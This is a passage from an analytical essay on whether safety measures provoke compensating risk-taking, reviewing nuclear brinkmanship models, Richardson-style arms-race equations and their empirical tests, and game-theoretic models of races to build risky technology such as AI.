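If a leader gives foreigners no weight, the measure doesn't make the leader any bolder, so expected foreign harm halves. Nearly all of that reduction remains even at a weight of 0.01. But a leader who counts foreigners equally would accept nearly twice as much risk as before, which removes most of the benefit. This supports Gentzel's claim, both for the most risk a leader would accept and for the risk leaders actually run. If neither side's leaders care about foreigners, the measure changes none of the quantities in Powell's game, so the risk they actually run stays the same.

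But the first column of results shows that the indifferent leader accepts eleven times as much risk as the one who counts everybody. Even after the food reserves have halved the harm, foreigners can expect about five and a half times as much harm from the indifferent leader as they faced from the other leader with no reserves. Raising the weight a leader gives to foreigners from 0 to 0.1 would bring expected foreign harm down to 50, as the reserves do, and doing both would bring it to 33. The reserves reduce expected harm because the leader is indifferent, but that indifference is also a large part of why foreigners need them. How much real leaders care about foreigners is a separate question, which surveys and war plans can help to answer.

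The two leaders may also differ in how much they care about foreigners. Suppose one counts foreigners fully and has a resolve of 0.91%, while the other is indifferent to them and has a resolve of 10%. If both know this, the first leader gives way and no crisis occurs. The reserves raise that leader's resolve to 1.67%, which is still too far below 10% to change the outcome. But if the two levels of resolve had been closer, the reserves might have led the more caring leader to hold out longer and made the outcome less certain, much as a partial missile defence can. Protecting bystanders could then make a crisis more dangerous.

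### Whether fewer accidents make a crisis safer

So far the examples have changed how bad a disaster would be. A government could instead try to make accidents less likely during a crisis, for example with better warning systems or tighter control over its weapons. Nalebuff (1986), in *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, as summarised by Powell, found that the total risk states run does not depend on how quickly a crisis becomes dangerous. If the danger builds up half as fast, states hold out twice as long and run the same total risk, because leaders in the model care about how much risk they run and not about how long the crisis lasts.

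Gentzel's CSIS article quotes a similar conclusion, that the risk of inadvertent escalation is "independent of position, posture, command, control, and technology", and notes that some experts consider many attempts at risk reduction essentially hopeless. Nalebuff's result does not support so broad a conclusion, because it holds only if leaders know how fast the danger is growing and can end the crisis whenever they like. It also does not cover wars started by a false alarm on an ordinary day, when no state is using the risk to gain anything, so fixing a faulty radar would still prevent such wars.

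The result also does not undermine the benefit of protecting bystanders. Such protection does not work by slowing the growth of danger, so leaders would not offset it by staying in a crisis longer. If Nalebuff is right about crises, reducing harm that leaders ignore is one of the few measures whose benefit they would not offset.

### When fighting itself creates the risk

In the simplest brinkmanship models, military power hardly matters, and states wait to see who backs down first. Powell changed this in a 2015 model in which a challenger that uses more military power also creates more risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. The model also gives a formal version of the stability-instability paradox, in which states use less force when it carries more nuclear risk.

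Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, argues that nuclear risk can also push a state to use more force, because each extra day of fighting brings another chance of a false alarm, a misread map or an attack on the wrong command centre. Short wars are therefore safer than long ones, and wars between evenly matched armies tend to last longest. On this argument, a state can reduce the nuclear danger by becoming strong enough to win quickly.

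In Schram's model, a defender chooses how strong an army to deploy, and this sets *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to make a move, and the defender decides whether to fight. A war ends conventionally at a rate of α/[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is lowest when the sides are equal, and turns nuclear at rate *n*. If an even war had a 2.4% chance of turning nuclear, a war that one side was 90% likely to win would have only about a 0.9% chance, because it would end sooner.

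To deter the challenger, the defender needs to meet two conditions. It has to be strong enough that it would really fight:

*p* ≥ 1 − α*v*/(*c* + *nN*)

It also has to be strong enough that the challenger would rather not:

*p* ≥ α*v*/(*c* + *nN*)

In each condition, *v* is how much that side values the prize, *c* is its cost of conventional fighting per unit of time, and *N* is the harm it would suffer in a nuclear war. Greater nuclear danger raises the strength the defender needs to be willing to fight, but lowers the strength it needs to discourage the challenger. Deterrence requires the higher of these two levels of strength.

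A measure to reduce nuclear danger can therefore raise or lower the defender's military needs. Suppose α is 1 and *c* is 5 for both sides, and a measure cuts *nN* from 5 to 3. If both sides value the prize at 6, the chance of winning that the defender needs rises from 60% to 75%, because fear of nuclear war had been helping to deter an attack. If both value the prize at only 3, the required chance falls from 70% to about 63%, because the main problem was the defender's own reluctance to fight.

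Schram suggests West Germany as an example of the first situation. Both sides valued it highly, and without nuclear weapons the West would have needed a larger army to protect it. Vietnam may be an example of the second. Using small nuclear weapons there would have made a wider nuclear war more likely, and the United States might then have been willing to carry on only with even more troops. Schram acknowledges that there were other reasons for not using these weapons.

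Schram's model also predicts that greater nuclear danger leads to fewer wars, which implies that lowering the chance of accidental escalation would make conventional wars more common. Nalebuff's result differs because states in his model can quit at any moment, so they can adjust exactly to a change in danger. In Schram's model, states cannot stop a war once they have begun it, so they adjust beforehand by choosing whether to fight and how strongly to arm.

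Schram uses the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956 to support the claim about quick, decisive force. The Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops, surrounded Budapest and defeated the revolution in about eight days. Powell's 2015 model predicts restraint in such a case, whereas Schram's can explain why Soviet leaders would want to finish before the West could intervene. But the case is not a strong test of the theory, because Soviet leaders also feared that the revolt would spread, which gave them a good reason to crush it quickly even without nuclear weapons.

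A large and sudden attack might also frighten the other side into a nuclear response. Schram leaves that possibility to future research, but it matters a great deal for the conclusion, because "use it or lose it" pressure could make a fast war more dangerous than a slow one.

### What holds across many kinds of bargaining

Each of these models sets particular rules for who moves when. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, look for results that hold whatever the rules are. In their model, only the defender knows how bad a war would be for it, and they use this private value as their measure of resolve, a simpler definition than Powell's. They call the crisis a "contest of nerves" when creating risk is equally burdensome for every type of defender.

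In any such contest, a defender that would suffer less in a war runs at least as high a total risk of war, and does at least as well on average. The proof rests on the idea that in equilibrium neither type of defender can gain by imitating the other. Let a weak type value war at θ₁ and a strong type at θ₂, with θ₂ the higher (or less negative) number. If a type faces a chance of war *q* and gets *S* from everything else, its expected payoff is *S* + *q*θ. Neither type gains by imitation if

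*S*₂ + *q*₂θ₂ ≥ *S*₁ + *q*₁θ₂

*S*₁ + *q*₁θ₁ ≥ *S*₂ + *q*₂θ₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (*q*₂ − *q*₁)(θ₂ − θ₁) ≥ 0. Since θ₂ is greater than θ₁, *q*₂ must be at least as great as *q*₁. This result does not depend on bluffing, signalling or the order of offers. If neither side would ever start a nuclear war on purpose, the result applies specifically to the risk of accidental war, and the stronger type also gets a better settlement when the crisis ends peacefully.

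The result compares two types of defender in the same crisis, when the rival cannot tell which one it faces, so it does not prove that every safety measure makes states bolder. A publicly known shelter programme changes the crisis itself, including what the rival expects and does. The result fits hidden protection better. A leader with secret shelters is in effect a stronger type that looks like a weaker one, and will tend to take at least as much risk as a leader without them. Secrecy can stop a rival from reacting to a measure, as Gentzel argues, but it does not stop the leader who knows about the shelters from becoming bolder.

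The pattern can reverse once states have other ways to compete. Western weapons helped Ukraine fight and brought a danger of wider war, but Kenkel and Schram point out that the West did not send them mainly to see whether Russia would back down. In these "contests of capabilities", a state that would do better in a full-scale war may also find it easier to take lesser actions.

In one of their numerical examples, a defender chooses between a mild action with a 5% risk of war and a strong one with a 20% risk. The strong action wins a larger share of the prize. The weaker type loses nearly as much from the mild action (0.45) as from the strong one (0.50), so it might as well take the strong one. The more resolved type loses only 0.10 from the mild action but 0.40 from the strong one, so it chooses the mild one and runs a quarter of the weaker type's risk, even though war would hurt it less.

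The reversal depends on this particular pattern of costs, and the paper treats which pattern holds in a given crisis as an empirical question. North Korea, for example, may be willing to run nuclear risks but has limited means for conventional war. Still, the reversal shows that greater safety need not lead to greater risk-taking if whatever makes a state safer also gives it an effective, low-cost way to respond mildly.

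### What the models assume

All of these models treat a government as a single person who compares expected gains and losses. They leave out frightened or angry leaders, and generals with their own aims. They also require leaders to have some sense of how large the risk is, but in the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates differed by a factor of at least 30. A leader in such a crisis probably could not distinguish a risk limit of 0.91% from one of 1.67%, so small changes in how bad a war would be may have no effect on what leaders do.

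Schelling's idea also assumes that wars can start or grow without anyone choosing them. Trachtenberg, whose work on Cuba Powell cites with approval, has questioned this. According to RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II 5*, he argues that the theory of inadvertent war rests to an extraordinary degree on one interpretation of how the First World War began in July 1914. Powell would presumably reply by citing the large body of later research on false alarms and the control of nuclear weapons. Brinkmanship can also work if leaders only believe that events might escape their control, as Trachtenberg found that American officials did in 1962. Leaders would then behave in much the same way even though the real danger was lower than the models imply.

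Powell simplifies the model further to keep the mathematics manageable. States can decide only when to quit, and cannot make a crisis more or less dangerous during it. The stakes stay fixed, and there is only one kind of nuclear attack. Powell describes the numerical results as suggestive, and the direction of the effects is more trustworthy than the percentages.

For risk reduction, the most important omission from these models is that a rival might build more nuclear weapons in response. Powell's rival never builds extra missiles to get through the new defence. In Schram's main model, only the defender can arm, and only with conventional forces. Schram notes that some of the results would not always hold if the challenger could arm too. These models therefore describe how leaders behave in a crisis with the nuclear arsenals they already have, not how a rival might change its arsenal over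 several years.

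## When states arm in response to rivals: models and statistical tests

Rivals have years between crises to build new weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a physicist and Quaker, began writing equations for this process while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Researchers studying arms races still often start from his equations, and *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) reviews later work on them.

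### Richardson's equations

Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms in two countries, A and B. Over time *t*, they change as follows:

d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. Richardson called *a* and *b* "fatigue", because the burden of existing arms slows further growth. The "grievances" *g* and *h* would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

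If *ab* is greater than *kl*, fatigue outweighs reaction and both countries settle at a steady level. If *kl* is greater, an increase by A leads B to arm, which leads A to make a still larger increase. In the model, countries with grievances then arm without limit.

The table shows two pairs of identical countries in yearly steps, using invented numbers. Every country starts with 40 units of arms, a fatigue of 0.5 and a grievance of 10. The pairs differ only in how strongly each country reacts to its rival's arms.

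| Year | Arms of each country, reaction 0.3 | Arms of each country, reaction 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 42 | 54 |
| 2 | 44 | 69 |
| 5 | 47 | 125 |
| 10 | 49 | 263 |

The first pair levels off at 50, while the second pair never levels off.

A competitive response can matter even without a runaway race. Suppose the first pair has reached 50 each, and then A finds a new reason to arm that raises its grievance from 10 to 14. If B stayed at 50, A would level off at 58. But B reacts, and A reacts to that, until A levels off at 62.5 and B at 57.5. B has added 0.6 units for every unit that A added.

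Food stored in a neutral country does not appear in these equations, so it should provoke no arming unless B sees the storage as a hostile act, which would raise *h*. The equations are less helpful for comparing weapons because they treat all arms alike. In them, a submarine that can only retaliate provokes B as much as a missile that can destroy B's silos.

Richardson wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Making the equations more realistic also complicates their predictions. Smith notes that three countries can have an unstable race even if each pair would be stable alone. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds the time governments take to decide. Once the delay passes a critical length, the steady level of arms becomes unstable, and arms may rise and fall in cycles.

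### Which weapons threaten a rival

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why some weapons alarm a rival more than others. One factor is whether attacking is easier than defending. If defence is cheaper, B can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than A did, A's reply will be smaller still, and the process dies out. This is Richardson's stable case. Before 1914, European leaders believed that attack had the advantage, which the war proved wrong, and they adjusted their military budgets sharply in response to one another.

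The other factor is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The two factors together give four situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states buy offensive weapons | A security dilemma exists, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
| **Weapons differ** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; an attacker's purchases give warning | "Doubly stable" |

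Real weapons are hard to sort this way. A fort cannot be used to invade anyone, but it can free its owner to act elsewhere. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that once Germany had fortified its western border, countries in Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies, because France could no longer march into Germany. The forts protected Germany but also made it more dangerous to its eastern neighbours.

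Nuclear weapons change which measures count as offensive and which as defensive. If each side deters the other by threatening its cities, a state that could protect its own cities could threaten its rival far more safely, so Jervis counts shelters and city defences as offensive. Stronger missile silos are defensive because they help a state retaliate without helping it strike first. Missile submarines are also mainly defensive, since they are of little use for finding and destroying the other side's submarines. If both sides relied on missile submarines, each could build as many as it liked and the other would have no military need to respond.

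On this argument, a measure that does not affect the rival's ability to retaliate gives the rival no military reason to arm. This applies to Gentzel's bystander protection, and also to a state making its own second-strike force harder to destroy, for example with new submarines. Richardson's equations predict that the rival would respond to the submarines, while Jervis predicts little or no response.

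Jervis raises two objections to this. Allies and rivals may treat the number of missiles as a sign of power and will, so a state may match its rival's submarines just to avoid looking weak. A state with more weapons might also wear down its rival's forces through a series of limited nuclear strikes. Jervis replies that both dangers depend largely on what leaders believe, and that the United States could influence those beliefs by insisting that extra weapons bring no advantage. He may be too optimistic about how much one government can shape what others believe. Neither objection is much of a worry for grain reserves, because states don't judge a great power's strength by how much food neutral countries store.

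Later work complicates the four situations. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states do best when defence has a large advantage and worst somewhere in the middle, rather than when attack has the largest advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence is strong, every state buys defensive weapons, so rivals can learn little about a state's intentions from these purchases. A state may then have to make large concessions to show that it is peaceful.

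### Rivals who are afraid and rivals who are ambitious

The effect of restraint depends on why the rival is arming. Cutting one's own weapons may calm a rival that is afraid but encourage one that wants to expand. Jervis calls the first pattern the spiral model and the second the deterrence model. A government that mistakes one for the other will either frighten a peaceful rival or tempt an aggressive one.

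States often underestimate how threatening they seem to others. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while British naval superiority would not let Britain conquer Germany. Jervis points out that Grey overlooked the British navy's ability to seize German colonies and cut off German trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew well.

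A spiral can start even when governments don't misunderstand each other. Glaser (1997) argues in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the security dilemma gives the spiral model a rational foundation, because states that want only safety can still have good reason to compete. On this view, arming is justified when the protection it brings outweighs the added danger from a more frightened rival. A state that arms when restraint would have left it safer has made a mistake, even if its fear was sincere.

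A government does not need to know whether its rival is frightened or ambitious before taking a measure that leaves both sides able to retaliate. A frightened rival loses nothing because it can still retaliate, and an ambitious one gains no opening to attack. Scrapping missiles would be much riskier if the government had misjudged its rival.

### How fear of a few hostile leaders spreads

Suppose most leaders would prefer that neither side arm, but a few would arm no matter what the other side did. In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show that even a small chance of facing one of those few can make an arms race certain.

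To see how, imagine that 1 leader in 100 always arms. Another 3 would arm if they saw at least a 1% chance that the other side would. Everyone can work this out, so the chance is now at least 4%. If 6 more leaders would arm at 4%, the chance rises to 10%, which worries still more of them. Let *F*(*p*) be the share of leaders who would arm if they thought the chance of the rival arming was *p*. Fear keeps spreading as long as

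*F*(*p*) > *p*

In this example, arming would stop spreading at 10% if no more leaders were willing to arm at that level of risk. If there is no such gap at any level, every leader arms, including those who know that their rival is almost certainly peaceful.

Baliga and Sjöström add a stage to the game in which the two sides exchange messages that are not binding and do not directly affect either side's payoffs. If leaders who always arm are rare enough, the game then has an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Talks can therefore prevent a race, but real negotiators may not manage it, because a hostile leader can send friendly messages too.

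In this model, a measure's military effect can matter less than what it reveals about the state that adopts it. A secret programme with no effect on the rival's missiles might still raise the suspected share of hostile leaders, and a small rise could start the chain. This supports Gentzel's case for leaving such work to independent institutions, because a public grain reserve run by a neutral country would reveal almost nothing about either rival.

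Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that toughness on one side encourages toughness on the other when leaders have little to lose from conflict and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, toughness tends to make the other side back off. A measure that reduces what the leaders who decide on war stand to lose from it could therefore turn a rivalry in which threats produce caution into one in which they produce counter-threats. This would not happen if the measure reduced only harm that those leaders ignore.

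### The case that the superpowers were not racing

All these models assume that governments arm with their rivals in mind, but arms programmes also have domestic causes. A navy may want new ships, a company may want contracts, or engineers may find they can build a better missile. Smith quotes the political scientist Dieter Senghaas, who called the action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false" and thought national arms policies mostly followed their own internal logic. The US congressman Les Aspin said in 1974 that the Defense Department's real competition was between the army and the navy.

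If this is right, most fears of a competitive response are exaggerated. Building shelters would affect a rival's arsenal as little as storing grain abroad would. But domestic interests can also use a rival's behaviour to argue for what they want. An air force that already wanted a new missile could justify it more easily by pointing to enemy shelters than to food stored for Brazilians.

*Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (Wohlstetter, 1974) found that US defence secretaries usually underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would build. This contradicts a popular version of the arms-race theory, in which American officials always overestimated future Soviet forces and built weapons to meet the exaggerated threat, forcing the Soviet Union to respond. The paper compared 51 of the secretaries' long-range predictions, made from 1962 to 1971, with what the Soviet Union actually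 built. The Soviet Union built more than the middle of the predicted range in 49 cases, and more than the top of the range in 42. On average, the real increase in intercontinental missiles was three times the middle prediction.

In a sequel, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Wohlstetter asked whether American nuclear forces had been growing at all:

| Measure of US strategic forces | Change |
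|---|---|
| Yearly budget, in 1974 dollars | From over $19 billion in the peak years of 1956–61 to $6.77 billion in 1974 |
| Total explosive power | Peak was 2.5 times the 1972 level |
| Area the weapons could destroy | Peak was nearly twice the 1972 level |
| All warheads, including those for defence | 1964 peak was about 30% above the 1972 level |
| Offensive warheads only | Up by about half between 1958–60 and 1972 |

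The third measure accounts for the energy that a large bomb wastes close to its target. It raises each weapon's explosive yield, in megatons, to the power of two-thirds, so an 8-megaton bomb counts as four 1-megaton bombs.

These figures are strong evidence against a runaway race on the American side. They are weaker evidence on whether the rivals reacted to each other. The United States began the 1960s with a large lead, and the Soviet build-up may have been a delayed response to it. The American budget fell from an unusually high level, partly because the air force retired nearly 1,500 medium bombers. The rise in offensive warheads is consistent with a change in the kind of force as well as its size.

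Wohlstetter accepted that rivals sometimes react to each other, but he described cases in which a larger perceived threat led to a weaker response, the opposite of Richardson's model. McNamara decided against a heavy missile defence for American cities because the Soviet Union already had so many missiles, and could build more, that a defence looked pointless. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because its planners underestimated the missiles and hydrogen bombs that would get past it.

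Wohlstetter also criticised the idea, close to Jervis's, that aiming at cities prevents arms races while aiming at weapons causes them. A US Navy study group had argued in 1957 that destroying the enemy's population would take at most 1,000 megatons, while attacking its forces would take at least 10,000. In 1960, it added that attacking forces would require practically unlimited weapons. A 1958 study by other analysts imagined the West building half a million missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that these would have cost more than the entire national income, and argued that any government would stop long before that. In Richardson's terms, fatigue becomes very strong once a programme crowds out everything else a country wants. But a government could waste a great deal of money before then.

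Paul Warnke, later the chief US arms negotiator, responded to Wohlstetter's articles, and the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits their exchange with influencing policymakers for decades. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favours a strong American arsenal, argues that the United States has never been the main cause of an action-reaction arms race. Its examples include Soviet build-ups that followed American inaction. But a state can react to a measure that is not the main cause of the rivalry, and this smaller reaction is what matters when judging safety measures.

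### Testing for reactions in military spending

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of Europe's two rival alliances from 1908 to 1914. Spending grew exponentially, which he took as support for the model. He also noted that other conflicts had begun without an arms race.

Later researchers usually estimate whether each of two rivals' yearly spending depends on the other's, after allowing for its own spending the year before. Some of the best evidence for Richardson's model comes from India and Pakistan. Smith reports signs of a stable reaction between their budgets from 1962 to 1997, but this relationship seems to have broken down at about the time both countries went nuclear. Nuclear weapons may have weakened the link, as Jervis's argument would suggest. The earlier pattern may also have been less reliable than it looked, because the estimates depend on how researchers measure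 spending and which other factors they include.

Tests for an arms race between Greece and Turkey have had disappointing results, even though the pair seems an obvious case. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, looked for cointegration, in which two series may drift over time but keep returning to a steady relationship with each other. They found some form of it, but not the kind Richardson's model predicts. Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou attribute the stalemate in research on this pair to the difficulty of capturing motives, since two countries can arm at the same time without racing each other.

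Smith concludes that data of this kind provide only limited evidence for stable Richardson equations. Other studies, known as spatial studies, compare many countries at once. Researchers add up the military spending of other countries, weighting neighbours or enemies more heavily, and test whether a country's own spending rises with the total. This gives them far more data than a single pair does, but they must decide in advance who threatens whom, and neighbours' budgets can rise together for many reasons other than reacting to each other. Such studies estimate an average reaction across many countries, which may be a poor guide to how Russia or China would respond to a particular American measure.

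Missile defence has been tested more directly, though the test measured attitudes rather than arsenals. Quackenbush and Drury (2011), in *National Missile Defense and (dis) Satisfaction*, used records of events between states from 1985 to 2004 and UN votes from 1985 to 2008 to test whether American programmes made other states less satisfied with the existing international order. A dissatisfied state has more reason to challenge that order, which could cancel the benefit missile defence brings by making American threats more believable. Quackenbush and Drury found "no support at all" for the claim that missile defence creates dissatisfaction (quoted in Carpenter and Grufman, 2011, *Where we mine academic/industry writing on nukes so you don't have to*). This result counts against the idea that missile defence caused a broad diplomatic backlash, but it cannot rule out a competitive response,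 because a government can build missiles to defeat a defence without changing how it votes at the UN.

### Nuclear weapons and bolder conduct

Another group of studies tests whether states with nuclear weapons behave more boldly. For pairs of nuclear states, Rauchhaus found signs that they do, but Bell and Miller did not. They disagree partly about the calculations. Bell and Miller (2013) report in *A replicated study on nuclear proliferation* that a computational error in the earlier study exaggerated the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons by a factor of several million.

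Failing to find a significant difference does not prove that there is none. Wars between nuclear states are so rare that one more or one fewer could noticeably change the estimate.

Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons. They argue that states develop wider interests after getting the bomb, and doubt that states use it as a shield for attacking countries with stronger conventional forces. If they are right, the increase in low-level conflict is weak evidence for risk compensation. But wider interests and a greater sense of safety are hard to separate, since a government may take on new interests partly because it feels safe enough to do so.

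*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (2024) examines differences in stability among nuclear-armed states, which makes it a more useful comparison for second-strike forces. In the paper's model, an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons makes conventional war much less likely. Making both sides' forces more secure would weaken that incentive. Jervis's harmless submarines could therefore give a rival no reason to build weapons but still make it more willing to fight a conventional war. Food for bystanders would not create this problem, because it does not affect the incentive to strike first.

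### Why spending that rises together does not prove a reaction

Two countries' military budgets can rise together because both fear a third country, because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both economies are growing. Smith points out that very different explanations can predict the same exponential growth, so we can't tell from the growth alone which is right.

The order in which two states arm does not reliably show which is reacting to the other, because governments often learn of a rival's weapons years before the rival deploys them. If state A plans a missile defence and state B responds by building extra missiles before the defence is ready, the data will show B acting first. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, discuss this problem of expectations, the difficulty of separating each side's effect on the other, and the possibility that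 reactions change over time.

There are also very few cases. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, and many of those, such as Britain and France, are not rivals. Fifty years of data on one pair provide fewer than fifty independent cases, because each year's budget depends heavily on the previous year's. Smith warns that with so little information and so many ways of measuring arms, researchers can keep adjusting their methods until the results confirm what they already believed.

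Governments also choose safety measures based partly on what they expect their rivals to do, which can bias the results in either direction. A state may build defences because it expects its rival to expand, making the defences look like the cause of an expansion that would have happened anyway. Or it may avoid the measures most likely to provoke its rival. Researchers could then study only the milder measures, and the average response would look misleadingly small.

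Budget figures may also fail to show a response, because a rival can respond without changing its total spending. For example, it could pay for decoys to fool a new missile defence by buying fewer tanks. Counting weapons would reveal some of these responses, but not improvements in accuracy or in how quickly a force can launch.

Cohen and Einav addressed a similar problem in road safety by studying changes in seat-belt use that followed new laws. For arms, researchers would need a safety measure whose timing did not depend on what either rival expected the other to do. Missile defences are a poor candidate because governments build them with particular enemies in mind. Grain reserves in neutral countries would be better, especially if those countries had built them to cope with drought. Researchers could then check whether nuclear-armed states changed their arsenals or war plans afterwards,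 though they would need more than one such case to be confident that the states had not responded.

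## Races to build risky technology, including AI

Some technologies are most dangerous while they are new and poorly understood, so rushing to get them first is itself a hazard, whereas an arsenal may sit unused for decades. Models of technology races describe how much safety each rival will give up for speed.

### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

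- Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

The number *e* measures the *enmity* between the teams, from 0, where they do not mind who wins, to 1, where a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome of the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

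Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, at a cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

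*s* = μ/(*en*)

If this is more than 1, the teams are completely safe. With μ at 1, two teams that hate each other (*e* = 1) have a 50% chance of ending in disaster. A third team raises the chance to 67%, because each team in a crowded race is unlikely to win and so has little to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the danger.

### What rivals know about each other

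Knowledge can make the race worse. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but the smaller its lead over the second team, the more it has to cut back on safety to stay ahead.

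However, secrecy between rivals can be more dangerous than sharing information. If enmity and μ are both halved, the chance of disaster for two teams that know only their own capability rises to 56%, while the other two figures for two teams stay the same.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that the effect of information depends on how decisive a race is, or how much a small lead in performance improves the chance of victory. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drastically cut safety if they learn that they are close. On balance, public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. This fits the earlier model, where even the smallest lead guarantees victory. A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into performance and too little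 into safety.

### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

In these models, rivals choose how careful to be with a technology whose dangers are fixed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines what happens when research makes the technology itself safer.

Two states compete for a decisive military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in every period. It can wait, use the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or (at level 2) use a less capable version that it understands better. Using the most capable version makes a state more likely to win the race but also makes a disaster more likely. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, so waiting is worthwhile if the rival waits too. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*, but if there is a disaster both states get −1.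 Since *e* is less than 1, both would rather lose than have a disaster.

Safety research makes each use of the most capable version less likely to end in disaster, but it can also lead states to use that version when they would otherwise have waited or chosen the milder one. If one state takes more risk, its rival comes under pressure to do the same.

Stafford and colleagues chart the result for a race that starts with one state ahead. Each use of the less capable version at level 2 carries a 5% chance of disaster, and each state has a 25% chance of learning more in every period. Solving their equations with these settings gives the following figures:

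| Chance of disaster each time a state uses its most capable version | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.3 | Chance that the race ends in disaster, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 4% | 8% |
| 22% | 4% | 24% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% |
| 6% | 6% | 6% |

A safety advance that cuts the danger of each use from 22% to 15% leads to fewer disasters between bitter rivals, who were already using their most capable versions. But it quadruples the overall danger between milder rivals. When the danger of each use is 22%, they both hold back while one is ahead and use the safer version if the other catches up. When it falls to 15%, both use the most capable version from the start. Even cutting the danger of each use to 6% leaves them worse off than when the technology was too frightening to use.

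So a safety improvement still reduces risk when rivals are already as reckless as they can be. In this model, lower enmity never makes the race more dangerous, but it does make partial safety improvements more likely to backfire, because rivals start out more cautious and have more room to take extra risks in response.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes hold back a safety advance until it is large enough to outweigh the extra risk-taking it encourages, or work on making a less powerful version of the technology safer so that states choose it instead. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers had refrained from fielding for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress on safety could convince governments that these weapons were safe enough while large risks remained.

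The sudden jumps in the table arise partly because states have only a few options. With a continuous range of choices, some of the compensation would probably be more gradual. The figures also depend on the assumption that rivals settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour, which real governments may fail to do. The main result still holds when three or more states race, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

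### Rivals that fall behind

It seems natural to expect the most danger when rivals are neck and neck. In this model it depends on how much the state that is behind (the *laggard*) hates losing, and on how well its cruder technology works. For a range of settings, Stafford and colleagues show that the product of those two numbers decides the matter:

- If the product is very low, neither state uses the technology until it is safe, and there is no danger.
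- If it is moderate, the laggard waits. The danger rises if it catches up, because both states then start using the technology.
- If it is high, the laggard gambles on technology it barely understands. The danger falls if it catches up, because it can then compete with a version it knows better.

If the leader pauses to work on safety, letting its rival catch up doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous. A rival that was already taking big risks may take fewer once the race is closer, but one that had been waiting may start to compete.

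*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) gives some support to the idea that competitors who are behind take more risks. Participants chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. Participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices, and a simple evolutionary model with a few conditional strategies reproduced the pattern. This is direct evidence of people responding to a rival's conduct, which arms data rarely provide. But the participants were individuals playing a game, and they did not have to answer to generals, shareholders or voters.

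A leader can also offer the laggard something in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement because each side loses by breaking it. When the rewards of being first are high, it works only if the gap between the rivals falls within a certain range.

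### Harm to people outside the race

Enmity in these models is the harm from losing the race divided by the harm from a disaster. A government that ignores foreign deaths counts less harm from a disaster, so it behaves as if enmity were higher.

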